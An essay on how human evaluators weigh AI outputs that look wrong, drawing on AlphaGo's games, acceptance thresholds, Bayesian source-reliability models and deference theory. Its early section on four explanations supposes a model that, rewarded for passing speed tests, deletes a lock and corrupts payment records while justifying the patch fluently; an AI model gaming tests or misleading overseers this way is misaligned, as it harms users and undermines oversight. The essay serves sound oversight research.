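# How human evaluators should respond to an AI that may know more than they do

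## The evaluator's problem: an output that looks wrong

People who build and use AI systems have to check what those systems produce. A radiologist reads a program's report on a scan, a programmer reviews code that an AI model wrote, and an office manager approves or blocks a payment proposed by an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software as well as answering questions). Checking is fairly easy when the evaluator, the person doing it, knows the subject better than the system does. It gets hard when the system may have information the evaluator lacks. Such a system is the evaluator's counterparty, a term from trade, where the other side of a deal may also know more than the buyer.

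The evaluator's problem is part of scalable oversight, which Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined in 2022 as, roughly, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes their definition beside one from 2016 that emphasized the scarcity of human attention. The same paper reports progress in limited scenarios but no known documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. In practice, then, much still depends on how a person responds to an output that looks wrong when they can't tell whether the system made a mistake or noticed something they missed.

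### Two games in Seoul

In March 2016, DeepMind, a London company, had its program AlphaGo play the board game Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo won four games to one. In two of the games it made moves that looked wrong to evaluators, and later analysis has largely settled whether they were.

In game 2, AlphaGo's move 37 put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where few professionals would have considered playing. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought it a mistake, and that a hundred or so moves later the stone was where it had to be for AlphaGo to win. Hassabis is not a neutral source, but an outside review also supports the move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzed the game with KataGo, a later Go engine, and found that it would have made one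 other exchange first and then played the same move.

In game 4, by contrast, AlphaGo's strange moves were bad ones. Lee played a wedge in the centre of the board at move 78, and AlphaGo replied badly at move 79. Its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate dropped only at move 87, according to remarks by Hassabis in NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). AlphaGo then made a run of very bad moves, followed by more strange ones towards the end, before resigning. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* records that these late moves lost points.

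Experts' first impressions of Lee's move were not quite right either. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reported the next day that Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating on the match, had gone over the game and become convinced that the "brilliant" move 78 did not work. KataGo's later analysis supports him, at least to the extent that the newer engine keeps a comfortable lead after the move in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020). Within three days, strong human players had mistaken a good move for a blunder and then an unsound move for a brilliant one.

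AlphaGo's own confidence also did not show in time whether a move that looked wrong was a mistake. Its estimate of its winning chances rose through the second half of game 2, when it was winning, and was still favourable when it made the error in game 4. In game 5, even the developers were unsure for a while. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, wrote that an early move had looked like a mistake but might have been a creative new idea. Redmond judged it a mistake worth perhaps five points. AlphaGo still won that game, so the result alone would have been a poor guide to whether the move was good.

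### Four explanations

Here, an output "looks wrong" if, leaving aside who produced it, the evaluator's own evidence makes it unlikely to be correct or good. This depends as much on the evaluator as on the output, and it can have at least four causes.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make a payments service faster, and the agent's patch deletes a lock, a piece of code that stops two processes from changing the same record at once. The deletion looks reckless. It may be a case of hidden knowledge, meaning that the output is right for reasons the evaluator cannot see. Perhaps a setting in a file the programmer has never opened already makes the database prevent such collisions, so the lock only wastes time. It may be an honest error, where the system was in effect trying to get it right but missed a second process that writes to the same records. It may be misaligned output, which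 serves some aim other than the evaluator's. Perhaps training rewarded the model for passing speed tests, and deleting locks helps it pass them even when this corrupts payment records. Or the agent may have misunderstood the request. The programmer wanted the service to be faster when thousands of people are paying at once, but the agent optimised for one user at a time, a case in which the lock is useless.

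The deleted lines are identical in all four stories. The facts that distinguish the stories are elsewhere, in a settings file, an overlooked process, the history of the model's training or an ambiguous sentence in the request, so even a careful rereading of the patch may not help. The agent's covering note may not help much either, since the model writes that too, and a mistaken or misaligned system can justify its work as fluently as a well-informed one.

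AlphaGo was trained to win, so the experts watching it had no reason to suspect it of losing on purpose. Evaluators of language models lack that assurance. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on supervising these models, Bowman (2023) did not assume that a model arguing for a claim believes it, and compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. A misaligned system may also know more than the evaluator, so superior knowledge does not by itself make an output safe to accept; the system must also be using that knowledge to help the evaluator.

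The fourth explanation is easy to overlook, partly because the evaluator may be the one who has misunderstood. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and gave no weight to the margin, so it would give up points it did not need for a slightly safer win. Late in game 2, commentators took its move 167 for a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance. Anyone judging its moves by points was using a different criterion from the program's. Such misunderstandings are often the easiest to clear up, since restating the request may be enough.

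### Four responses and one threshold

In Seoul, Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team and a strong amateur player, placed AlphaGo's stones wherever the program indicated, so nobody had to decide whether to allow move 37. If he had been able to veto moves, he would have been an evaluator in the full sense, because he would have had to make that decision before anyone knew how the game would end.

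An evaluator in that position can accept the output and act on it as it stands. The evaluator can also discount it by giving it less than full weight, for example by moving an estimate only part of the way towards the system's figure or running the new payments code on one transaction in a hundred. Giving an all-or-nothing output no weight amounts to rejecting it. To challenge the output is to demand further evidence whose result should depend on whether the output is right, such as a test of the patch under heavy load. Asking the agent whether it is sure doesn't count if it would say "yes" either way. Withdrawal, unlike the other three responses, applies to a class of outputs. For example, the programmer might stop using the agent's patches to anything that handles money until stated conditions are met.

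For the plain choice between accepting and rejecting, a little arithmetic gives the dividing line. Let p be the probability that the output is right. Accepting a right output gains G, accepting a wrong one loses L, and rejecting yields zero. The expected value of accepting is then

pG − (1 − p)L.

This is greater than zero when pG > (1 − p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(G + L) > L, and so the evaluator should accept when

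p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. With G = 1 and L = 4, it is 4/5, or 0.8. An output with a 90% chance of being right is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average. One with a 70% chance is worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, even though it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss from a mistake to the gain from a success. If the loss is ninety-nine times the gain, the threshold is 0.99. If the loss is a quarter of the gain, as it might be when a chemist screens cheap candidate molecules, the threshold falls to 0.2, and it makes sense to act on some outputs that are probably wrong. Whether an output is right and whether to act on it are separate questions, and people who treat them as one will be too timid with cheap experiments and too bold with expensive ones.

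One of the two simplifications the formula makes is that rejecting the output leaves the evaluator no worse off. If rejecting it leaves them worse off by C, perhaps because they must spend a day doing the work by hand, the threshold drops to (L − C)/(G + L). With C = 1 in the example above, it is 0.6.

The calculation also assumes that all wrong outputs are equally harmful. Honest errors may be scattered and mostly mild, while a misaligned output may do damage where it is most harmful. In an invented example, an evaluator thinks an output is 85% likely to be right, with a gain of 1, 14% likely to be an honest error, with a loss of 4, and 1% likely to be misaligned, with a loss of 100. If every wrong output caused a loss of 4, the expected value of accepting would be 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. Including the larger loss from misalignment makes it 0.85 − 0.56 − 1.00 = −0.71. The average loss from a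 wrong output rises from 4 to about 10.4, and the probability of being right needed to justify accepting rises from 0.8 to about 0.91. An evaluator might therefore care about why an output would be wrong as well as how likely it is to be wrong.

### Where the probability comes from

To use the threshold, the evaluator needs a value for p, which a sense that something is off does not supply on its own. Estimating p takes a base rate, a prior probability and likelihoods. A base rate is how often something happens in a relevant group of cases, such as the share of a system's past patches that turned out to be sound. A prior probability is what the evaluator believes before looking at the particular case, and a base rate is often the best source for it. A likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given explanation were true. Here the evidence is that the output looks wrong to the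 evaluator, who needs one likelihood for that evidence if the output is right and another if it is wrong.

Counting cases is the easiest way to put them together. Take a system whose outputs are right 95% of the time, and an evaluator to whom 60% of the wrong outputs look wrong, but also 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 950 are right and 95 of those look wrong. Fifty are wrong and 30 of those look wrong. So of the 125 outputs that trouble the evaluator, 95 are fine, and p is 0.76. That falls just short of the 0.8 threshold. Now let the system improve until it is right 99% of the time. The same evaluator, reacting in the same way, is troubled by 99 right outputs and 6 wrong ones, p rises to 0.94, and the decision flips. (A surprising output should also shift the evaluator's opinion of the system that produced it, which this count leaves out.)

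The chance that a human would play a move is the wrong number to use in this calculation, because it does not measure the chance that the move is bad. Google reported that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, and Lee's move 78 got the same figure. Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo, explains in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that one of the program's networks learned to mimic the preferences of human experts, and that the search it guides can override those preferences when it finds something better. A tiny probability therefore shows that a move is unlike human play. How much this counts against the move depends on how often such moves by the program turn out badly, and someone would have to collect data to find that base rate.

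Lists of famous successes don't show how often an output that looks wrong turns out to be right. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, describe several moves that broke textbook rules and worked, including an early corner invasion that at least one professional soon tried in an official game. They were writing for DeepMind and picking out innovations, so we can't estimate a rate from their examples, though they do show that hidden knowledge happens. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because a system that is right 99% of the time on routine work may do much worse on the problems where its outputs start to look odd.

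Like the base rate, the likelihoods can change, because they depend on how much the evaluator knows. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested simple oversight protocols on people who knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, so they had a rough base rate. The protocols brought no overall advantage. The paper also reanalysed more hopeful earlier results and found that they were probably partly due to evaluators knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In the example, the share of errors that look wrong would fall from 60%, and the share of good outputs that look wrong might well rise from 10%, until looking wrong was hardly any evidence of an error.

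### Where the problem arises

Different people encounter the problem at different points. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a division of labour in which an operator may monitor single outputs, a domain expert may take the borderline cases, and developers may study a system's behaviour over time. Three situations matter most, and they differ in what is at stake and in whether anyone ever learns if the output was correct.

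The first is rating outputs during training. One mistaken rating does almost no harm, but many ratings together shape what the system learns to produce. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, the rating can be checked against it, but essays and research plans often have no such answer, so their ratings are treated as correct from then on.

Evaluators who review AI work in use see everything from the wording of a memo to a diagnosis, so their threshold has to vary with the task. They tend to find out late, if at all, whether an output was right. Bad code may fail within a week or run for years without trouble, and a patient who recovers may have done so despite the advice.

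Approving an agent's proposed action usually carries the highest stakes per decision, since a transferred payment or a deleted database can be hard to get back. The evaluator also has the least information for these decisions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that agents can act faster than a person can review, or outside the reviewer's expertise, and that open-ended agent work often lacks answers anyone can check. Before that, someone has to decide which actions to review. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models the human as a player who chooses when to oversee an agent whose autonomy is at issue.

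In both reviewing and approving, evaluators get more evidence about the outputs they accept, because those get used and sometimes show their faults, while rejected outputs are usually discarded. For example, the evaluator with the 95% system and the 0.8 threshold rejects all 125 outputs that look wrong, which is the correct policy at those stakes. Of the 875 outputs that get through, 855 are right, so the filter seems to the evaluator to work 98% of the time. Unless someone goes back to test the rejected outputs, the evaluator can't discover that 95 of them were good and that most of the rejections were therefore mistaken.

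## What a surprising output says about the claim and about its source

So far, the evaluator's estimate of the system's accuracy has stayed at 95% or 99%, whatever the system produced. In practice, one strange output can change that estimate. Suppose an AI system checking a company's accounts flags a supplier as fictitious, but the company's accountant has dealt with that supplier for ten years. The supplier may be fictitious after all, since the system is usually right about such things. Or the system may be less accurate than the accountant thought, since its claim looks plainly false.

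The accountant should revise her beliefs about both the supplier and the system. She can't revise them separately, because the more she trusts one, the more the system's flag counts against the other.

### A source that either knows or guesses

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a simple Bayesian model of this problem in 2003. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) sets out its formulas and tests it against its main rival. In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable source makes the report in question with probability a, whether or not the report is true. The evaluator doesn't know which kind of source this is.

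The model roughly fits an evaluator who gives a system a 0.9 chance of knowing the answer and has no idea what it does when it doesn't know, even though real sources are neither perfect nor random.

Let h be the evaluator's probability for the claim before the report, and r the probability that the source is reliable. The report can come about because the claim is true and the source is reliable, which has probability hr, or because the source is unreliable and happened to make this report, which has probability (1 − r)a. Trust after the report, r′, is the reliable source's share of the total:

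r′ = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a].

Belief in the claim, h′, also counts the times when an unreliable source was right by luck:

h′ = [hr + h(1 − r)a] / [hr + (1 − r)a].

Suppose the accountant puts the probability of fraud at 0.05 and the probability that the system is reliable at 0.9, and that a is 0.5. In 10,000 cases like this one, the system is reliable in 9,000, and in 450 of those the supplier is fictitious and the system reports it. In the other 1,000 cases the system is unreliable and makes the report 500 times, 25 of them correctly. That makes 950 reports, of which 475 are true and 450 come from a reliable system. The accountant's belief in the fraud therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.50, and trust in the system falls from 0.90 to 0.47.

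If a is 0.01 instead, the unreliable source makes the report only 10 times in its 1,000 occasions, so 450 of the 460 reports come from a reliable source. Belief and trust both end at about 0.98. The accountant started with the same doubts and trust as before, so the difference comes entirely from how often a source that didn't know would make this report.

A general test follows from writing trust as odds, the probability that the source is reliable divided by the probability that it isn't:

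r′ / (1 − r′) = [r / (1 − r)] × (h / a).

The report multiplies the odds by h/a, so trust rises if h is greater than a and falls if it is less, however much the evaluator trusted the source to begin with. In the example, the odds start at 9 to 1. They fall to 0.9 to 1 if a is 0.5, and rise to 45 to 1 if a is 0.01.

### How likely was this particular mistake?

Evaluators who see a strange output tend to ask how likely the claim is. The test also requires them to estimate how likely the system was to make an error of exactly this form if it didn't know the answer, and they often skip this step.

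A lawyer asks a language model for a precedent on an obscure point, and the model supplies a judgment that settles it, complete with parties, court and year. The lawyer knows the field well but has never heard of the case, and gives it a 0.05 chance of being real. Language models are known to make up citations with this kind of detail. If half the model's failures on such requests look like this, a is 0.5, and the accountant's first set of numbers applies. The lawyer should then put the chance that the case exists at about even and trust the model much less on case law.

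A surprising output can raise trust in its source when it comes with an intricate argument that holds up under checking. Suppose a mathematician believes a conjecture, and a model returns a claimed refutation in forty steps. She can't verify all of it, but every step she tries holds, and an odd-looking lemma near the start turns out to be exactly what a later step requires. A model that had gone wrong would seldom produce that. If only one failure in a hundred would survive her checks this well, a is 0.01, and the refutation should raise her trust in the model even though she gave it only a 0.05 chance of being right.

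The value of a depends on how carefully she checked the argument, and if she only skimmed it for fluency, a may be close to 1. The model also assumes that a reliable source would certainly have made the report if the claim were true, which is generous for a forty-step proof. If a reliable system would produce such an argument only one time in ten when the conjecture is false, then the number to compare with a is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. This is below the 0.01 used for a, so her trust should fall from 0.90 to 0.82.

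An evaluator can believe a very specific claim about as much as they already trusted its source, but the specificity is no reason to trust the source more, even if nobody would be likely to hit on the claim by accident. Suppose the evaluator's trust that an agent is reliable is 0.90, and the agent reports a bug on line 4,127 of a 10,000-line program. A blind guess would land on that line one time in 10,000. A reliable agent would name that line only if the bug were there, and before the report the chance of that was also one in 10,000. Since a reliable agent and a blind guesser were equally likely to name the line, trust in the agent stays at 0.90. Belief that the bug is on that line rises from 0.0001 to about 0.90, because if the agent is reliable the bug is there.

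Matters are worse if guesses cluster. Perhaps line 4,127 is in a function with an alarming name, and one bad guess in a hundred lands there. Then a is a hundred times h, and both belief and trust end near 0.08. To estimate a, somebody has to go through the system's past errors and see what they looked like. The evaluator must also describe the output in the same way for h and for a. The lawyer would go wrong by setting a very low because the exact case name was improbable, while leaving h at 0.05 for the chance that some such case existed. (None of this counts the effect that distrusting surprising reports has on what a system learns to report.)

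### When the evaluator's judgement is at fault

The value of h comes from the evaluator's own judgement, which is fallible as well. Let e be the probability that the evaluator's reasoning about this sort of question has gone badly wrong. Suppose that sound reasoning gives the claim a probability of 0.01, and that when the reasoning has failed the claim is as likely true as false. Then

h = (1 − e) × 0.01 + e × 0.5.

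If e is 0.1, h is 0.059, almost six times the figure the evaluator would have used without considering their own mistakes. With a at 0.03 and trust in the system starting at 0.90, trust falls to 0.75 if the evaluator leaves e out, because h is then below a, but rises to 0.95 if they include it, because h is then above a. The report also raises the evaluator's estimate of the probability that their own reasoning failed in this case, from 0.10 to 0.81.

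The even chance assumed in that calculation may be too high. If only a tenth of such odd-looking claims are true when the evaluator has no useful view, h is 0.019, and trust falls after all. Evaluators can estimate e by reviewing old disagreements that were later settled and counting how often their first impression was wrong. The commentators on AlphaGo's match in Seoul would have found that theirs had been wrong in some cases and right in others.

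### Sources that are wrong more often than right

In the Bovens–Hartmann model the worst possible source is useless, so a report never lowers belief in the claim. Erik Olsson's model of 2011 allows for something worse. It treats reliability as a number x between 0 and 1, the probability that the source reports truthfully. At 0.5 the source might as well toss a coin, and at 0 it is always wrong. The evaluator spreads probability over all the values of x, and belief depends on their mean, M:

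h′ = Mh / [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)].

If the mean M is below 0.5, the source's report is evidence against the claim. When a source with a mean of 0.2 asserts a claim that the evaluator had given a probability of 0.5, that probability drops to 0.2. Merdes and colleagues call such a source anti-reliable.

Trust changes by reweighting the values of x. The model multiplies the weight on each value by

[xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)] / [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)],

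which favours the values that made the report more probable. Working this through for the mean shows that trust rises only when h is above 0.5. Olsson's model has no counterpart of a, because it deals in yes-or-no claims, where a source that is wrong has only one wrong thing to report. For the accountant, a mean of 0.9 takes belief in the fraud only to 0.32.

Taking the opposite of an anti-reliable system's answer helps an evaluator when there are two possible answers, but much less when there are many. If the system names one line in a 10,000-line program, ruling out that line leaves 9,999 to search.

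### Why reports alone cannot establish reliability

Merdes and colleagues simulated both models. Each simulated evaluator received ten reports about one claim from one source, and updated its belief and trust after every report. The researchers combined 21 levels of true reliability, from always wrong to always right, with 21 base rates for the claim, and ran each combination 1,000 times. The evaluators began with trust of about two-thirds. The researchers compared them with one evaluator that never changed its trust and another that knew the source's true reliability from the start.

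When the evaluators began with no view on the claim, the two models that updated their trust in the source were about as accurate as the evaluator with fixed trust, and all three did poorly when the source was usually wrong. Olsson's model can represent such a source, but it couldn't identify one.

Suppose an evaluator is undecided about a claim and has two-thirds trust in a source that, in fact, always lies. The first lie raises the evaluator's belief in the falsehood from 0.50 to 0.67. Trust doesn't change, because the undecided evaluator had nothing to check the report against. When the source repeats the lie, it matches what the evaluator now thinks, so belief rises to 0.80 and trust to 0.70, just as they would if the source were consistently telling the truth.

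The researchers then gave the evaluators the true base rate as a starting belief. This helped Olsson's model judge its sources, especially when the base rate was close to 0 or 1, and made it more accurate when sources were usually wrong. But large errors remained. At extreme base rates with very reliable sources, the model did worse than it had without the base rate, because its starting belief was so strong that the reports barely changed it. An expert evaluator with firm views could be in a similar position when a very good system disagrees with them.

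Updating report by report has a further problem. After one surprising report, belief in the claim and trust in the source are no longer independent, because the claim is true mostly in the cases where the source is reliable. An evaluator who carries forward only a separate number for each ignores that connection. If the accountant's system flags the supplier twice, with a at 0.5, separate updating ends with belief at 0.74 and trust at 0.47, while treating both flags together gives 0.66 and 0.64. The joint calculation still assumes that an unreliable system's outputs are independent of each other. If the system repeats its previous output, the second flag adds no information.

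Treating all the reports together is the correct Bayesian method, but in the Bovens–Hartmann model a reliable source is always right, so a single contradiction reduces trust in the source to zero and returns belief in the claim to its starting level. That seems too strict for language models, which can give different answers to the same question on different runs and still be right most of the time.

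The underlying problem is expectation-based updating, Merdes and colleagues' term for judging a source by whether its reports fit one's current beliefs. Outcome-based updating instead compares past reports with what turned out to be true. People trust a pregnancy test because earlier results matched actual pregnancies, and their own hunch about the result has little influence. An evaluator can use the formulas to respond to one surprising output, but the starting value of r has to come from checked cases.

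### How people revise the two beliefs

People judge claims by their sources, and they also judge sources by what they claim. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, ran five experiments on this with short invented scenarios. In one, Michael, who is either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommends either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough.

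The first experiment had 99 participants, most of them recruited through Lund University's e-mail lists. They rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, learned who had made it, and rated it again. Reliable sources raised the ratings by an average of 1.84 points, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. Another 131 people rated the source before and after reading the claim. Expected claims raised the source's rating by 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12.

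The team repeated both experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 79 people in each. Reliable sources again raised belief in the claim, by 2.23 points, and unreliable ones lowered it by 1.73. Expected claims again improved the source's rating, by 0.51. The effect of unexpected claims was less clear, with an estimated drop of 0.20 and a plausible range from a drop of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22. This may be because the unexpected claims surprised this group less. Before hearing the source, participants gave those claims 4.31 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.96 in the Lund sample.

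The last experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants read that a source had made an expected or unexpected claim to someone else, then rated a new, neutral claim from the same source. Those who had read the expected claim rated the new one 0.64 points higher than those who had read the unexpected claim. Comparisons with a group that saw only the neutral claim were inconclusive, so it isn't clear whether the unexpected claim lowered ratings more than the expected claim raised them.

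When unreliable sources lower belief, that fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's. I would not lean on it too heavily.

A drug addict who recommends valium has an obvious motive, so some of the drop in trust in that scenario may come from suspicion about why he is making the claim. The participants also had no information about the mistakes an unreliable source usually makes. Collins and colleagues predicted that trust would fall after any claim with a prior below 0.5, which is the h-and-a test with a set to 0.5. The experiments therefore don't show whether people would adjust for a more or less likely form of error.

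### Reliability depends on the model and the task

For AI systems, checked cases come mostly from tests with known answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, built by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Models answer without search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. The firm then calculates a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. This is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, so it bears directly on a.

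Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. This rate is not the share of answers that are wrong, but the published scores allow an estimate of that share for three of the models, leaving aside partly correct answers.

| Model | Guessing rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Belief in a surprising answer |
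|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 4% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 7% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 21% | 0.20 |

The last column applies the Bovens–Hartmann formula to an answer that the evaluator had given a 0.05 chance of being true. It uses the share of right answers as r and the guessing rate as a, and treats every guess as if it took the same form. Opus 5.5 has the highest share of right answers of the three, but a surprising answer from it deserves the least belief because it guesses much more often. The exact figures apply only to short factual questions under these test conditions.

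They also go out of date quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. By November it had risen to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol improved on its predecessor overall but lost three points on the firm's coding index, mainly because it more often left key facts out of answers about code. An evaluator who had come to trust the old version's answers about code would have needed to check the new version's.

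Even within one version, reliability varies by subject. When Jackson and colleagues compared models across six domains, models from three laboratories took the top places. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, and a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

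Benchmarks can also mislead about ordinary work. Epoch AI has tried leading models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it applies to people. In October the two leaders averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the employee standard (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). So r should start from a record on the same kind of task, or from a cautious guess if there isn't one.

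### What stated confidence is worth

A system may attach a confidence to its output, such as "95% sure". If the system is well calibrated, about 95% of the claims it labels that way are true, and the evaluator can use the number almost unchanged. Otherwise, the label is still evidence, but its value depends on how often the system attaches it to right answers and how often to wrong ones.

Suppose a system labels 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong answers "95% sure". The label then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. An answer that had a 50% chance of being right now has a 60% chance, well below 95%. If the system applied the label equally often to right and wrong answers, the label would not change the odds.

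AA-Omniscience gives a rough check on this because it tells models to answer only if confident, so a model that follows the instruction is in effect claiming confidence whenever it answers. In the 2025 results, OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort got 39% of the questions right and had a guessing rate of 81%, which implies more wrong answers than right ones. The newer models in the table do much better, but an answer from Opus 5.5 is still about five times as likely to be wrong as one from Argon. A model's decision to answer is therefore stronger evidence that the answer is right for some models than for others.

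The test has only one cut-off, between answering and declining, so it can't show whether a model's "90% sure" is more reliable than its "70% sure". To use stated confidence, an evaluator can record it and whether each claim turns out to be true, separately for each kind of task, then check how often the "90% sure" claims were right.

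## Deference to an expert who shares your aims

A patient and a good doctor want the same result, and the doctor knows more about how to get it. An evaluator would like to have the same relationship with an AI system. Whether the system really shares the evaluator's aims is a separate and harder question, but even if it does, the evaluator has to decide how far to follow it when its output looks wrong. Philosophers call it deference when a person lets another's judgement replace or influence their own because they expect it to be more accurate. Much of the disagreement among philosophers is about whether the other's judgement should replace the person's own or only influence it.

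### Adopting the expert's probability

Philosophers call the simplest rule Reflection. If the expert gives a claim a probability of 0.7, the listener should too. Write π for the listener's probabilities, P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set of opinions that the expert might hold. Then for every claim q,

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q),

where the bar means "given that". The formula uses all the expert's opinions at once, while an evaluator usually sees only one of them. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, proves that this makes a difference only with one contrived family of experts.

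Reflection leads to a contradiction when experts aren't sure that they deserve deference. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest. Suppose a hospital wants to follow whichever of its two radiologists, Ana and Ben, reads scans better, and nobody is certain which of them that is. Ana gives herself a 0.8 chance of being the better one. If the hospital supposes that the expert's opinions are Ana's, Reflection requires it to adopt them all, including the 0.8. But under that supposition Ana is the expert, so the probability that she is must be 1.

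The usual repair is New Reflection. The listener imagines telling the expert that she is the expert, and adopts the opinions she would then have:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ).

Ana would be certain once she was told who is better, so the contradiction disappears. But the new rule also allows deference to people nobody should follow. Suppose Ana and Ben are so humble that whichever of them is better assigns a probability of 0.8 to the other being better. A hospital that considers them equally likely to be better still satisfies New Reflection, since either of them would be certain after being told. Yet if the hospital let the better radiologist bet on who is better, it would lose every time, while it would break even on average by always betting on Ana. Dorst and colleagues call such an adviser an anti-expert.

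### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. On their account, you defer to an expert if, whatever the choice, you would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with your own, keeping your own goals. They prove that this is equivalent to a rule about estimates, which they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any number t,

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t,

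where E(X) is the expert's estimate of X and E_π is the listener's. If all you learn is that the expert's estimate is at least t, yours should be at least t as well. For a yes-or-no claim, learning that the expert is at least 70% confident should make you at least 70% confident.

An expert can pass without being certain that they are the better reader. If Ana would give herself a probability of 0.9 when she is the better reader, and Ben would give himself 0.8 when he is, then in both cases the expert is closer to the truth than a hospital that gives each of them a 50% chance.

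The link with decisions is easiest to see when there are two options. Let X be the payoff of the first minus the payoff of the second, and set t at zero. Total Trust then means that whenever the expert prefers the first option, the listener who learns this also expects it to do at least as well. On average, following the expert's choice costs nothing. Now suppose that Total Trust fails. The expert values a gamble at 10 or more, but the listener, on learning that, would value it at only 8. Offer them a choice between the gamble and a sure 9. The expert takes the gamble in just those cases where the listener would rather have the 9, so the listener shouldn't hand over the decision. (If the expert's estimates sometimes fall between 9 and 10, a slightly larger sure sum does the job.)

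Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every scoring method that rewards honest estimates. A single benchmark score therefore can't establish that an AI system deserves Total Trust. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which the expert beats the listener on squared error for every claim and still doesn't deserve this kind of trust. In essence, four of ten similar claims are true, and the listener gives each a probability of 0.4. The expert gives 0.9 to five claims, four of which are true, and 0.4 to the other five, which are all false. The expert's average squared error is 0.165, against 0.24 for the listener. But if the acceptance threshold is 0.85, the expert would act on five claims of which only 80% are true and would lose on average. The listener would act on none and lose nothing.

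### A forecast of 75%

Few experts deserve trust on everything, so the useful version of the rule is local, applying only to certain questions, such as those about the weather. *Local Trust*, an essay based on Dorst and colleagues' paper, works through an example with a forecaster called Alice. Here is her record, converted to counts over 60 days.

| Alice's forecast of rain | Days | Days with rain |
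|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 20 | 14 |
| 25% | 24 | 6 |
| 0% | 12 | 0 |

It rains on 24 of the 60 days, so a listener who hasn't heard the forecast gives rain a 40% chance. Alice is at least 75% confident of rain on 24 days, and it rains on 18 of them, or 75%. Her record meets the condition at the other levels too, so the listener can totally trust her about rain. But when she gives exactly 75%, it rains on 14 days out of 20, so a listener who hears that forecast should go from 40% to 70%.

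A bet shows what those five points are worth. It pays 28 if it rains and costs 72 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 0.72. A listener who ignores Alice never bets, and so neither gains nor loses. One who lets Alice decide bets on 24 days, wins 18 times and finishes 72 ahead. A listener who hears the forecast and then decides does best, betting only on the four days when Alice is certain and finishing 112 ahead.

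The listener adds only knowledge of Alice's past forecasts, which requires no meteorology. An evaluator can likewise add knowledge of a system's past claims by recording how often those it was "90% sure" of came true. The margin can be small, though. If it had rained on 13 of those 20 days instead of 14, the listener who let Alice decide would have finished 28 behind.

### Facts that only the evaluator has

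An evaluator may also know something about the case itself. Ned Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* distinguishes database experts, who have more information, from analyst experts, who are better at judging how one fact bears on another. AlphaGo was purely an analyst expert, because its opponent, Lee Sedol, could also see every stone on the board. In office work, the evaluator often has facts that the system lacks, because the system hasn't been to the meeting or spoken to the customer.

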